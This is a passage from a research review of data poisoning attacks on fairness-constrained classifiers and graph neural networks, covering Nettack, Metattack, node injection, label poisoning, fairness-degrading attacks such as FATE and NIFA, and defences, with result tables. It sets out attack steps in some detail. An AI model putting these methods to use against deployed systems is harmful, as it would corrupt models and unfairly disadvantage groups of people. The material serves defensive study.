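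Chan and Tong's attack caused much more unfairness, but it was hardly stealthy. In their abstract, they describe using a small fraction of poison and preserving performance, but in these experiments half the final training set was poison. Accuracy fell in all twelve combinations of dataset and model, by 4 to 42 points. The attack's advantage was clearest on decision trees, where the anchoring attack often had little effect and on COMPAS made the model slightly fairer.

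### Are models trained to be fair easier to poison?

The models attacked in that table were all ordinary ones. A developer can also train a model under a fairness constraint, which limits the gap between groups on the training data. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) argues that such a constraint helps the attacker.

Equalised odds compares error rates within four cells, one for each combination of group and label. In the COMPAS training data, the smallest cell held 7.2% of about 2,111 examples, or 152 people. An attacker with a 10% budget can add 211 examples. Ordinary training gives each example equal weight, so a model can misclassify all the poison and still get most of the data right. But if the attacker puts all 211 in the smallest cell, they make up 58% of it. A model that classifies the 152 clean examples correctly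 and the poison wrongly then has a measured error rate of 58% in that cell. To satisfy the constraint exactly, it must either fit some of the poison or make errors at the same rate on the other group.

Chang and colleagues' attack put most of its poison in the smallest cell. At the 10% budget, an unconstrained model fit the labels of almost none of the poisoned points, while a model with a tight fairness constraint fit about 20% of them. The attack was designed to lower overall accuracy, and the majority group lost the most accuracy under the constraint, whereas the minority lost the most without it.

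The weaker of the two kinds of attacker tested could only select real examples with their true labels, and the stronger could also flip labels. The table gives the worst result for each measure on COMPAS with 10% poison. The fairness gap is the equalised odds difference on test data.

| | No constraint | Gap limit of 10 points | Gap limit of 1 point | No gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean data | 93.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
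| Accuracy, selection only | 87.6% | 80.6% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| Accuracy, selection and flips | 84.8% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 68.3% |
| Fairness gap, clean data | 21 points | 11 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| Fairness gap, selection only | 26 points | 29 points | 37 points | 53 points |
| Fairness gap, selection and flips | 28 points | 28 points | 39 points | 55 points |

The constrained models lost two to three times as much accuracy as the unconstrained one, and the strictest was the least fair on new data. Chang and colleagues write that exact fairness led to the largest drop in accuracy. At this budget, the exactly fair model had the lowest accuracy, but the model with a 1-point limit fell further because it started higher. The pattern also held on UCI Adult, where selection and flips lowered accuracy by 5.0 points for the unconstrained model and 12.9 for the model with a 1-point limit.

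Poison hurt the fair models more even when the attacker computed it for the unconstrained model rather than tailoring it to them. With selection only, the unconstrained COMPAS model lost 6.1 points to this poison, and the constrained ones lost between 12.5 and 16.6.

A bigger concern is that Chang and colleagues removed the 40% of COMPAS examples that were hardest to classify, then made those same examples available to the attacker. Without the removal, logistic regression reaches only 66.6% accuracy on COMPAS. The comparison between models is still fair because all of them faced the same conditions, but the drops may differ in size on messier data.

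Theory suggests that the answer depends on which kind of fairness the developer enforces. Konstantinov and Lampert proved in 2021 that, on some data with groups of unequal size, a small share of poison can badly damage any learner that must choose from a fixed set of fair classifiers. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues showed in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) that the learner can avoid much of this damage by deciding some cases at random.

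Let α be the attacker's share of the training data and r the group's share of the honest data. Blum and colleagues proved that the attacker can shift a fixed classifier's apparent approval rate in the group by at most

α/((1 − α)r + α).

With 1% poison, the shift is about 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the data and 50 points for one that makes up 1%. A learner that must satisfy statistical parity can correct for the shift by deciding that share of the group's cases at random. For the smaller group, this affects half of its cases, which are 0.5% of all decisions. The loss of accuracy stays roughly proportional to α, the poisoned fraction, as it does for a learner with no fairness constraint.

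The loss is larger under equal opportunity and can grow as √α, so 1% poison could lower accuracy by on the order of 10 points. Randomness does not solve the problem for equalised odds, and on some data the attacker can force a large loss even with very little poison. This agrees with the experiments of Chang and colleagues, whose fair models had to satisfy equalised odds and already made some decisions at random.

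## How is a model that learns from a graph poisoned?

The attacker usually adds or removes links. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as people and their friendships, or research papers and their citations. A graph neural network (GNN) predicts something about a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a node by changing which nodes it is linked to, without altering its features.

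Most experiments use citation graphs. Each node is a paper, its features record which words appear in the abstract, and its label is the paper's topic. The developer knows the labels of perhaps 10% or 20% of the papers and uses the GNN to predict the rest. The links between papers help because papers mostly cite others on the same topic, a tendency called homophily.

### Averaging over neighbours

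A simple GNN replaces each node's value with the average of its own value and its neighbours' values, then classifies the node by the sign of that average. Suppose a node and its three neighbours all hold the value 1, so the average is 1. If an attacker links the node to five nodes that hold −1, the average becomes (4 − 5)/9, or about −0.11, and the predicted class flips. A node with only one neighbour needs three such links, which bring its average to (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2. In general, a node with d agreeing neighbours flips after d + 2 such links, so nodes with fewer neighbours are easier to flip.

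Most GNNs average more than once, so an attacker can influence a node without changing its features or links. Suppose node T has a single neighbour N, which has no other links, and both hold 1. The attacker links N to six nodes that hold −1. After the first round of averaging, N holds (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5 and T still holds 1. After the second round, T holds (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, which is most of the way to the boundary. But no number of extra links to N would make T negative here, and indirect attacks are weaker in experiments too.

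Attacks usually target the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. For each node, the GCN takes a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, multiplies the result by learned parameters, sets negative numbers to zero, and then sums and multiplies again. The link between nodes u and v has weight 1/√((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)), where d_u and d_v are their numbers of links. A neighbour with one link therefore counts twice as much as a neighbour with seven.

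### Training and testing on the same graph

Developers often train a graph model on all the nodes, including those whose labels it will later predict. If a fraudster links a new account to respectable ones, those links affect both the training and the prediction for that account. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, point out that an attack on the test nodes is then also an attack on the training data. Poisoning and evasion are easier to tell apart with a spam filter, where the attacker either alters the training emails (poisoning) or disguises a new one (evasion).

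An experimenter can still separate the two effects by changing the graph and then either keeping the parameters learned from the clean graph, which is an evasion attack, or retraining on the changed graph, which is a poisoning attack. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) study attacks that make a GNN unfair to a group of nodes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, they write evasion and poisoning as a single optimisation problem in which only the training graph differs.

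### Nettack: attacking one node

Zügner and colleagues built a targeted attack called Nettack. It can change links and, in graphs with word features, add or remove words. It works in three steps:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph. The surrogate is a GCN that does not set negative numbers to zero, so its class scores are simply S²XW, where X holds the features, W the learned parameters, and S² applies the weighted sum twice.
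2. For every permitted change, calculate the target's new scores and how far the best wrong class would lead the correct one.
3. Make the change that gives the largest lead, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

Nettack avoids the bilevel problem by holding the weights W fixed throughout. Each calculation is quick because only nodes within two links of the target affect its score. The researchers trained real GNNs on the finished graph to test whether the poison still worked after retraining.

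They also wanted the changes to look plausible. In many real networks the number of nodes with x links falls roughly as x^(−α), so Nettack runs a statistical test of whether the degrees before and after the attack could come from the same such curve. It rejects any change that pushes the test statistic above 0.004, whereas a conventional test at the 5% level would tolerate 3.84. This is less strict than it sounds. The test assumes two independent samples, but the two graphs share nearly all their links and would look alike anyway. (The likelihood formula printed in the paper also adds the logarithms of the degrees, where a falling curve requires subtracting them.)

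Each target's budget was its number of links plus two, the same number that flips a node in the averaging example. The next table gives the share of targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly. The random attack links the target to nodes of other classes. The indirect attack changes only five of the target's neighbours.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Clean | Nettack | Random links | Nettack, indirect |
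|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (papers) | 2,810 | 7,981 | 90% | 1% | 61% | 67% |
| Citeseer (papers) | 2,110 | 3,757 | 88% | 2% | 60% | 62% |
| PolBlogs (political blogs) | 1,222 | 16,714 | 93% | 6% | 36% | 86% |

Choosing links carefully mattered, since random links left most of the targeted papers intact, but access to the target mattered more. Random links attached directly to the target did at least as much damage as optimised changes made through its neighbours, and far more on PolBlogs.

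The poison also worked on other kinds of model, including DeepWalk, which learns from the links alone. On Cora-ML, DeepWalk's accuracy on the targets fell from 82% to 2%. A direct attacker who could see only 10% of the graph still did significant damage, while an indirect attacker needed to see about 75%.

Accuracy fell from 100% to 5% even for targets with 100 links or more. The attack's budget grew with the number of links, however, so links may still offer some protection.

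### Metattack: lowering accuracy everywhere

An attacker who wants errors across the whole graph can't treat the model's parameters as fixed, because the attack is meant to make training go wrong. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) took gradients through the training steps, much as the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues did, but with respect to the graph. Their attack is now usually called Metattack.

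The attack represents the graph as a table with a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for each unlinked pair. It treats these entries as continuous values so that it can take a gradient. It trains a surrogate for 100 steps and calculates how a small change in each entry would affect the final loss. It then flips the single entry estimated to raise the loss most, adding or deleting that link, and trains a new surrogate before choosing the next entry. Since the attacker doesn't know the test labels, the strongest version uses the surrogate's own predictions in their place.

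Zügner and Günnemann changed 5% of the links in each graph and compared Metattack with a simple rule called DICE, which randomly deletes links within classes and adds links between them. DICE had an unfair advantage because it knew all the true labels. The table gives the GCN's error rate on the unlabelled nodes.

| Graph | Links changed | Clean | DICE | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | about 400 | 16.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
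| Citeseer | about 190 | 28.5% | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| PolBlogs | about 840 | 6.4% | 11.2% | 22.5% |

On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignored the links. About 71% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were new links between nodes of different classes. DICE adds such links too, so the kind of link cannot explain why Metattack did so much more harm than DICE. Zügner and Günnemann did not explain the difference.

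To locate the harm, they poisoned a quarter of the links in Cora-ML and tested a GCN on the clean and poisoned graphs, using parameters learned from each. With clean parameters, the GCN lost only about two points of accuracy on the poisoned graph. With poisoned parameters, its accuracy was only about 50% even on the clean graph. Removing the bad links after training would therefore not repair the model.

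Metattack was less effective when the attacker could see only part of the graph. With access to 30% of the nodes and a budget of 10% of the links, it raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 21.2%, but on Citeseer only from 28.5% to 28.7%, an increase within the margin of error.

### Adding new nodes

Rewiring assumes the attacker can alter links between existing nodes, which outsiders often cannot do. A member of the public can't delete someone else's friendship, but can open a new account and send friend requests. Node injection attacks similarly add new nodes and link them to the graph, leaving all existing nodes and links unchanged.

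The attacker also chooses the new node's features, which partly makes up for having few links. In the averaging example, one new neighbour holding −1 would lower the average only from 1 to 0.6, but one holding −5 would lower it to −0.2. Word features can't be that extreme, but the attacker can fill the new node with words typical of another topic. A GCN also gives extra weight to a neighbour with few links.

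In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, Lan and Yuan (2026) trained a program called TIRBA to design such nodes by trial and error. It submits a node, observes how the victim model's prediction scores change, and receives a reward when the loss on the model's original prediction rises. To narrow the search, it starts from the average features of the class that the model scores second highest. With one new node and one link per target, TIRBA achieved a misclassification rate of nearly 94% on Pubmed, a graph of 19,717 medical papers.

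In that setting the one link always goes to the target, so TIRBA learns only which features to give the new node. It penalises the use of too many features but does not forbid it. TIRBA attacks a model that is already trained, so it is an evasion attack and the 94% is not a poisoning result. The new node would become poison if it were still in the graph when the developer next trained the model, but Lan and Yuan did not measure how much damage it would then do.

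### Changing only the labels

An attacker who can't change the graph may still control some of the labels. A GNN usually trains on few labelled nodes, and each one influences many unlabelled nodes around it, so a few wrong labels can do a lot of harm.

Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, tested two attacks that Lingam and colleagues published in 2024. Both replace the GNN with a simpler surrogate whose response to changed labels is easier to calculate. One, called NTK, is designed for two classes, and the other, SMulti, for several. On Cora-ML, either attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to about 65% by changing 10% of the known labels, which was 28 labels in a graph of more than 2,800 nodes. Metattack had to change about 400 links to lower accuracy by half as much on the same graph, though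 the two experiments trained their models differently.

The harm sometimes grew faster than the budget. On Citeseer, NTK lowered accuracy from 74% to 67% at a 10% budget and to 37% at a 20% budget.

### Defences against an attacker who knows them

Many defences for GNNs are based on an observation about Nettack or Metattack. For example, both attacks tend to link dissimilar nodes, so Jaccard-GCN deletes links between papers that have few words in common. GNNGuard instead reduces the influence of dissimilar neighbours inside the GNN. Researchers usually tested such defences with poison computed for an undefended GCN, so the attacks were not adapted to the defences.

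Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, tested defences against adaptive attacks, which are built with full knowledge of the defence. They sorted 49 published defences by type, picked seven popular ones before running any experiments, and designed an adaptive attack for each.

Against Jaccard-GCN, the attacker only has to search among links that the filter would keep, and a first working version of the attack took about half an hour to develop. The attack on SVD-GCN took three days. SVD-GCN replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns, which removes most of the links that Nettack adds. The adaptive attack instead favours links that match those patterns, often to nodes that are already well connected. Changing 2% of the links in Cora-ML pushed SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24%. Deleting genuine links was unusually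 effective against GNNGuard, which looks for suspicious neighbours.

Mujkanovic and colleagues compared defences by the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. Adaptive attacks reduced this area by 40% on average, and almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN against attacks on the whole graph. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the data, and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median, kept some advantage in some settings. The budget needed to attack a single node was usually proportional to its number of links, as the averaging example suggests. Attacks on the whole graph broke well-connected and poorly connected nodes about equally.

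These attackers knew the model, its parameters and all the data, which few real attackers would. The results therefore describe a worst case, and most come from two small citation graphs. Still, they show that a high score against an old attack is little evidence that a defense is robust. Adaptive attacks can expose weaknesses, but ruling them out takes a mathematical proof called a certificate.

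### Language-model features and contrastive training

Better features could make a GNN less dependent on its links. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, replaced simple features such as word counts with features that language models produced from each node's full text. They combined eight ways of making these features with three types of GNN.

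The table shows how a GCN performed against Nettack with simple features and with features from E5-Large, one of the stronger language models in the study. Each target had more than ten links, and the attacker made five changes to each. Ogbn-products is a graph of Amazon products, and Tape-arxiv23 consists of computer science papers from 2023 or later.

| Graph | Simple features: clean | Simple features: attacked | E5-Large: clean | E5-Large: attacked |
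|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.5% | 58.2% | 87.3% | 62.9% |
| Pubmed | 89.5% | 70.9% | 91.1% | 83.3% |
| Ogbn-products | 84.7% | 75.1% | 88.8% | 85.8% |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 68.5% | 56.4% | 77.8% | 67.5% |

The better features cut the loss by more than half on Pubmed and Ogbn-products, but made only a small difference on Cora and Tape-arxiv23. Ma and colleagues write that language-model features are consistently more robust, but their results do not quite support this. With GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, accuracy on the attacked Cora nodes was 52.1% with features from an OpenAI model and 54.0% with word counts.

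Language models may have seen the older graphs during their own training, which could make them look more robust than they are, so Ma and colleagues included Tape-arxiv23. They also deliberately trained E5-Large on varying amounts of test data. This raised its accuracy under attack but left the relative drop in accuracy about the same.

Robustness also depended on the choice of GNN. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from the average over its neighbours, was the most robust of the three. With word counts as features on Cora, it kept 65.5% accuracy under Nettack, 7 points more than the GCN.

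An attacker can also rewrite the training texts. This did less harm than changing links, but doing both could do more harm than changing links alone. On Pubmed, a GCN with E5-Large features had 84.7% accuracy after Metattack alone and 77.1% when the attacker also rewrote sentences.

Bissessur and colleagues propose CoLAT, a defence against poisoned labels. It uses contrastive learning, in which a second network learns to give linked nodes similar internal descriptions if their labels agree and different ones if they don't. Nodes whose labels fit their neighbours poorly get high suspicion scores. CoLAT relabels each of the most suspicious nodes with the label to which the classifier currently gives the lowest probability, trains the classifier on the result, and repeats. The next table compares CoLAT with an ordinary GCN on Cora-ML.

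| Labels changed | NTK: ordinary GCN | NTK: CoLAT | SMulti: ordinary GCN | SMulti: CoLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 83.8% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| 5% | 76.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 64.7% | 77.7% | 66.7% | 78.8% |
| 20% | 53.8% | 66.9% | 49.3% | 74.7% |
| 30% | 46.3% | 53.4% | 35.6% | 67.4% |

Correcting labels only partly explains why CoLAT works. In one run with 28 poisoned labels, it corrected 10 but made 13 clean labels wrong, leaving 31 wrong labels, and accuracy still rose by 12%. At the 20% budget, using the second network only once, to filter labels before training, gained about 1 point against NTK and 8 against SMulti, compared with 13 and 26 for the full method. Training on labels that keep changing seems to stop the classifier from relying too much on any of them.

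CoLAT depends on homophily, the tendency of neighbouring nodes to share a class. On Actor, a graph whose neighbours often belong to different classes, it did no better than ordinary training against weak NTK attacks and raised accuracy by about 4 points against SMulti. On a graph of 169,000 papers, when SMulti changed 30% of the labels, it also raised accuracy by only about 4 points, to 25%.

Neither Ma and colleagues nor Bissessur and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who designs the poison to get around it. Given what happened to the seven older defences, the figures in both papers are best read as results against existing attacks.

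### Do the older figures still hold?

Graph models still have the old weaknesses, but the most dramatic figures depended on large attack budgets and test conditions that favoured the attacker. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 453,000 experiments rerunning seven attacks. It found that earlier studies often failed to tune the victim model properly and chose too few well-connected targets, which are harder to attack. Its own 50 targets per run included the ten most connected and ten least connected nodes that the model had classified correctly.

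With a budget of one change per target, Nettack made a retrained GCN misclassify 33.5% of the targets on Cora and 36.4% on Citeseer. This is consistent with the near-total failure reported in 2018, when the budget was larger and a target with three links faced five changes. A simple rule that chose links from nodes' degrees and features, without a surrogate model, caused misclassification of 15.5% of the targets on Cora and 16.3% on Citeseer.

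Nettack did most of its damage without corrupting the model's parameters. On Cora, a GCN that kept its clean parameters misclassified 29.6% of the targets in the altered graph, only 4 points fewer than after retraining on that graph. A targeted attack therefore usually works mainly by altering the target's neighbourhood, whereas Metattack mostly damages the parameters.

Metattack's results also look weaker today. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, changing 20% of the links in Cora lowered the accuracy of a GCN with word-count features by about 6 points. Zügner and Günnemann had reported a drop of 8 points from changing only 5% of the links. The two studies used different versions of the Cora graph and trained their models differently, so the gap may be due more to the graphs and models attacked than to Metattack itself.

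With GNNGuard, the same one-change Nettack attack caused only 7.5% of targets to be misclassified on Cora and 6.0% on Citeseer in the new benchmark. But Ngo and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew neither the victim's model nor its defence, and they did not study attacks designed to defeat a particular defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues had already used such attacks to weaken seven defences, including GNNGuard.

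## How can a poisoned graph disadvantage one group of nodes?

The attacker adds links that push deserving members of one group towards rejection and undeserving members of the other towards approval. A graph neural network averages information from each node's neighbours, so the new links change its predictions for both groups. Overall accuracy often falls by only one or two percentage points, so a developer who monitors only accuracy will probably miss the attack.

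### Linking people who differ in class and group

In *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022) studied graphs where every node has a class label and a sensitive attribute, such as gender or home region. Their attacker adds random links between nodes that differ in both.

Suppose a lender's GNN scores each applicant by averaging the applicant's value with those of the neighbours, where 1 means creditworthy and −1 means not. The lender approves anyone with a positive score. Three creditworthy applicants in group B each have three creditworthy neighbours and two who are not, so each scores (1 + 3 − 2)/6, or 1/3. Three applicants in group A are not creditworthy, and each has two creditworthy neighbours and three who are not, so each scores −1/3. The attacker links each of these three applicants in B to all three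 in A. The nine new links lower the scores in B to −1/9 and raise those in A to 1/9, so all six predictions flip. If each group has 20 applicants and the lender used to approve 10 from each, it now approves 65% of group A and 35% of group B.

If all six applicants had been in group B, the same nine links would have caused the same six errors, but the three wrongful rejections and three wrongful approvals would have cancelled out, leaving B's approval rate at 50%.

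In symbols, let the gap be A's approval rate minus B's. An attack changes it by

(ΔFP_A − ΔFN_A)/n_A − (ΔFP_B − ΔFN_B)/n_B,

where FP counts wrong approvals, FN counts wrong rejections, n is the size of the group and Δ means the change. The nine links raise FP_A and FN_B, and both widen the gap. Hussain and colleagues used this formula to predict the effect of four ways of choosing links, then tested them on real graphs.

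| The new links join | Predicted effect on the gap | Effect on real graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Different classes, different groups | More errors in both groups, all pushing the same way | Largest shift on all three graphs |
| Different classes, same group | More errors in one group, partly cancelling out | Little on Pokec, a clear shift on DBLP |
| Same class, different groups | Fewer errors in both groups, partly cancelling out | No significant shift |
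| Same class, same group | Fewer errors in one group | Slight shift on Pokec, minor on DBLP |

Hussain and colleagues used two samples of the Slovak social network Pokec. Pokec-z has about 67,000 users and Pokec-n has about 66,000. The GNN predicted each user's field of work, and the sensitive attribute was the user's region. They also used DBLP, a graph of 20,111 computer scientists linked by co-authorship. The GNN predicted whether each person works on databases, and the sensitive attribute was gender.

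The attacker increased the number of links in the graph by 5% to 30%. On Pokec-z, adding 10% (about 62,000 links) widened an existing gap between the two groups' approval rates from a GCN to roughly 20 points. Creating an equally large gap in favour of the other group required adding 20%. Accuracy hardly changed, although the results are shown only as curves. Attacks designed to lower accuracy had little effect on the gap.

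Adding still more links eventually narrowed the gap. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the attacked nodes end up with such unusual neighbourhoods that the GNN learns to recognise them.

The attacker must know every link, feature and sensitive attribute, but only some of the labels. A surrogate model predicts the rest, and an attacker with labels for only 10% of the nodes could still do much of the damage. Two GNNs designed for fairness, FairGNN and NIFTY, also became less fair under attack. Randomly dropping links during training did not help significantly, even when the defender dropped only links between nodes that differed in class and group.

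Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such an attack, for two reasons. The smaller gender group makes up 18% of DBLP, so wrongly rejecting another tenth of that group lowers overall accuracy by less than 2 points. On Pokec, an ordinary GCN is already wrong about roughly 30% of users, so some of the predictions an attack flips were probably already wrong.

### Choosing each link with a gradient

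An attacker can also choose links individually instead of at random. Kang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning*, proposed an attack called FATE, which treats the choice as a bilevel problem:

maximise b(θ(G′)) over all graphs G′ within the budget,

where θ(G′) minimises the training loss on G′.

Here b measures unfairness. For statistical parity, it is the difference between one group's approval rate and the overall rate. FATE smooths b to give it a useful gradient. It trains a surrogate and calculates a meta-gradient, which estimates how changing each link would affect b after training, much as Metattack does for accuracy. To save time, it ignores effects carried over from earlier training steps. It then changes the highest-scoring links in a few batches, retraining the surrogate between batches.

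Kang and colleagues call the attack deceptive because the victim stays accurate. They found this in their experiments, but the method does not enforce it. The upper line does not reward accuracy, and the lower line is just the victim's ordinary training.

FATE had consistent but modest effects. The attacker had the same knowledge as in the random-link attack. On a small version of Pokec-n, changing 5% of the links widened a GCN's gap from 7.1 to 9.3 points, and changing 25% widened it to 12.1. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.3%.

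Kang and colleagues also tested random links between nodes that differ in class and group. On their version of Pokec-z, adding 20% more links this way produced a gap of 25.4 points, compared with 8.8 for FATE, and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. They nevertheless judged this older attack unreliable, because at a 5% budget it narrowed the gap from 6.6 points to 2.2. The links probably favoured the group that was initially behind, so the gap closed before it opened in the other direction. They report only the size of the gap, not which group is ahead, so their results would not show such a reversal. An attacker could avoid the problem by using the surrogate to check which group is ahead and linking the opposite pair of categories.

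FATE also widened the gap of FairGNN, which is trained to make predictions independent of the sensitive attribute. When FATE changed 10% of the links in Pokec-z, the gap rose from 7.0 to 9.0 points. But FairGNN was no fairer than the ordinary GCN before the attack, so this is a weak test of whether fairness training protects a model.

A second version of FATE targets individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar predictions. In this version, b adds up the squared differences between the predictions for each pair of people, giving more weight to similar pairs. In the experiments, two people counted as similar if they shared many neighbours. The evidence for this version is thin, because on Pokec-n FATE raised the measure from 0.9 to between 1.2 and 1.5 by changing 5% of the links, while adding random links raised it to 1.6.

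### Attacking fair models without changing accuracy

Zhang and colleagues designed their attack, G-FairAttack, to keep accuracy stable. It tries candidate links one at a time and scores each by how much it would widen the gap between groups, minus a penalty for any change in the training loss. It then makes the highest-scoring change, retrains the surrogate model and repeats. On a Facebook graph, the attack changed the training loss by less than 0.5%.

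The attacker knows the graph, the sensitive attributes and the training labels, but not which method the victim uses to make its model fair, so the surrogate has to stand in for models made fair in different ways. Zhang and colleagues trained the surrogate to reduce total variation, which measures how much the two groups' score distributions differ. They proved that total variation is an upper bound on three common fairness penalties (one of them only under an extra condition), so keeping it low also keeps those penalties low.

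They tested this design by poisoning the Credit graph, changing at most 1% of its links. The gap rose from 6.7 to 8.1 points for FairGNN, and from 6.4 to 11.3 for EDITS, which alters the graph to reduce bias. Without the total variation term, the attack still produced gaps of 7.9 and 10.5 points. These differences from the full attack are small given the variation between runs, so the term may add little.

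The FairGNN result is also hard to interpret. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the unattacked FairGNN had a gap of only 2.7 points on Credit. The two measurements of the unattacked model differ by 4 points, which is more than the attack's apparent effect.

Some of the harm to fair models occurs even without poisoned training data. When Zhang and colleagues changed 5% of the links in a Pokec graph only after training, the gap between groups rose from 1.4 to 2.6 points for FairGNN and from 1.9 to 4.3 for EDITS. For an ordinary GCN, it fell from 7.1 to 5.1. They attribute this drop to the attack's surrogate model, which was trained to be fair, while the GCN was not.

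### Adding fake accounts

All three attacks change links between existing nodes. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your Models Still Fair?*, left those links alone and added new nodes instead. Their attack, NIFA, has three steps:

1. Train a GCN and make repeated predictions with random parts of it switched off. Nodes whose predictions vary most are probably near the decision boundary. The more uncertain half of each sensitive group become the targets.
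2. Divide the fake nodes equally between the two groups, and link each one to random targets in its assigned group only.
3. Adjust the fake nodes' features to widen the gap while keeping the surrogate accurate. Retrain the surrogate between rounds of adjustment, and keep each feature within the range found in the real data.

An attacker can easily change the decision for nodes the model is uncertain about. In the averaging example, an applicant whose ten values average 0.05 would be approved. Adding one fake neighbour with the value −1 lowers the score to (0.5 − 1)/11, or about −0.05, so the lender rejects the applicant. Fake neighbours with the opposite features can raise scores in the other group.

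The attack added 102 fake accounts on Pokec-z, 87 on Pokec-n and 32 on DBLP, equal to 1% of the labelled nodes and about 0.15% of all nodes. These accounts were unusually well connected, with 50 links each on Pokec and 24 on DBLP. Luo and colleagues describe these figures as the average in the original graphs, but their counts of nodes and links give averages of about 18 on Pokec-z and 6 on DBLP. A defender could use that difference to find the fake accounts.

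The next table shows the statistical parity difference, in points, before and after the attack.

| Victim | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 7.1 → 17.4 | 0.9 → 10.1 | 3.8 → 13.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 4.3 → 6.2 | 1.7 → 3.3 | 4.3 → 10.2 |
| FairGNN | 1.9 → 5.7 | 1.4 → 6.1 | 2.0 → 5.9 |
| FairVGNN | 3.8 → 11.0 | 1.9 → 3.5 | 1.9 → 8.0 |
| FairSIN | 1.7 → 9.5 | 0.4 → 11.8 | 0.2 → 10.9 |

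The last three models are designed to be fair. Before the attack, all three were fairer than the GCN on Pokec-z and DBLP, unlike FairGNN in the FATE experiments, so these results are better evidence that fairness training offers little protection. GraphSAGE held up well on Pokec but not on DBLP. The GCN's accuracy fell by less than 1 point on the Pokec graphs and by 2.5 points on DBLP.

Defences built to preserve accuracy did not reliably preserve fairness. GNNGuard reduced the gap between groups after the attack from 13.5 to 7.4 points on DBLP but increased it from 10.1 to 13.8 on Pokec-n. ElasticGNN reduced the gap on all three graphs, though never to its original level. Luo and colleagues also left the most uncertain nodes out of the training labels, which weakened the attack on Pokec-z but did not fully undo it.

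They also recommend strengthening links between groups as a defence, because NIFA worked less well when its fake nodes could link to both groups. Yet the attack by Hussain and colleagues worked by adding links between groups. Both findings can hold because the effect of a link depends on the information it carries. In the lending example, links between creditworthy members of A and B are harmless, but links between creditworthy members of one group and bad risks in the other do harm. Separating the groups does not always increase unfairness either. When Kang and colleagues randomly added links within groups and removed links between them, the gap on Pokec-z shrank slightly. NIFA's effect probably depends heavily on the features of its fake nodes.

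### Which results can be compared?

The published figures come from different graphs, budgets and victims, so only rows in the table below with the same tester, graph, victim and budget can be compared directly. "Random links" means links between nodes that differ in class and group.

| Tested by | Graph and number of links | Victim | Attack | Links changed or added | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
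| Hussain and colleagues | Pokec-z, 617,765 | GCN | Random links | 10% | Little change | about 20 after attack |
| Luo and colleagues | Pokec-z, 617,958 | GCN | Random links | 0.8% | 71.2% → 69.8% | 7.1 → 6.6 |
| Luo and colleagues | Pokec-z, 617,958 | GCN | NIFA | 0.8% | 71.2% → 70.5% | 7.1 → 17.4 |
| Kang and colleagues | Pokec-z, 20,550 | GCN | Random links | 10% | 68.4% → 67.7% | 6.6 → 13.5 |
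| Kang and colleagues | Pokec-z, 20,550 | GCN | FATE | 10% | 68.4% → 68.7% | 6.6 → 7.5 |
| Luo and colleagues | DBLP, 57,508 | GCN | Random links | 1.3% | 95.9% → 95.5% | 3.8 → 3.3 |
| Luo and colleagues | DBLP, 57,508 | GCN | FATE | 1.3% | 95.9% → 94.9% | 3.8 → 3.6 |
| Luo and colleagues | DBLP, 57,508 | GCN | G-FairAttack | 1.3% | 95.9% → 95.1% | 3.8 → 6.8 |
| Luo and colleagues | DBLP, 57,508 | GCN | NIFA | 1.3% | 95.9% → 93.4% | 3.8 → 13.5 |
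| Zhang and colleagues | Credit | EDITS | G-FairAttack | 1% | Not given | 6.4 → 11.3 |

The name "Pokec-z" refers to two graphs of very different sizes. The one Kang and colleagues used has about a ninth as many users as the other and a thirtieth as many links, so 10% of its links is about 2,000, compared with 62,000 in the larger graph.

The DBLP rows come closest to a fair comparison, and NIFA clearly performs best in them, but the conditions favoured it. NIFA can choose the features of its new nodes, while the other attacks could change only links. The random-link attack had a budget of 1.3%, although Hussain and colleagues had never tested it below 5%. To save time, Luo and colleagues also limited G-FairAttack to the most promising 0.01% of candidate links. Zhang and colleagues had found that results stayed similar when they considered between 0.05% and 1% of candidates, but that range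 does not include 0.01%.

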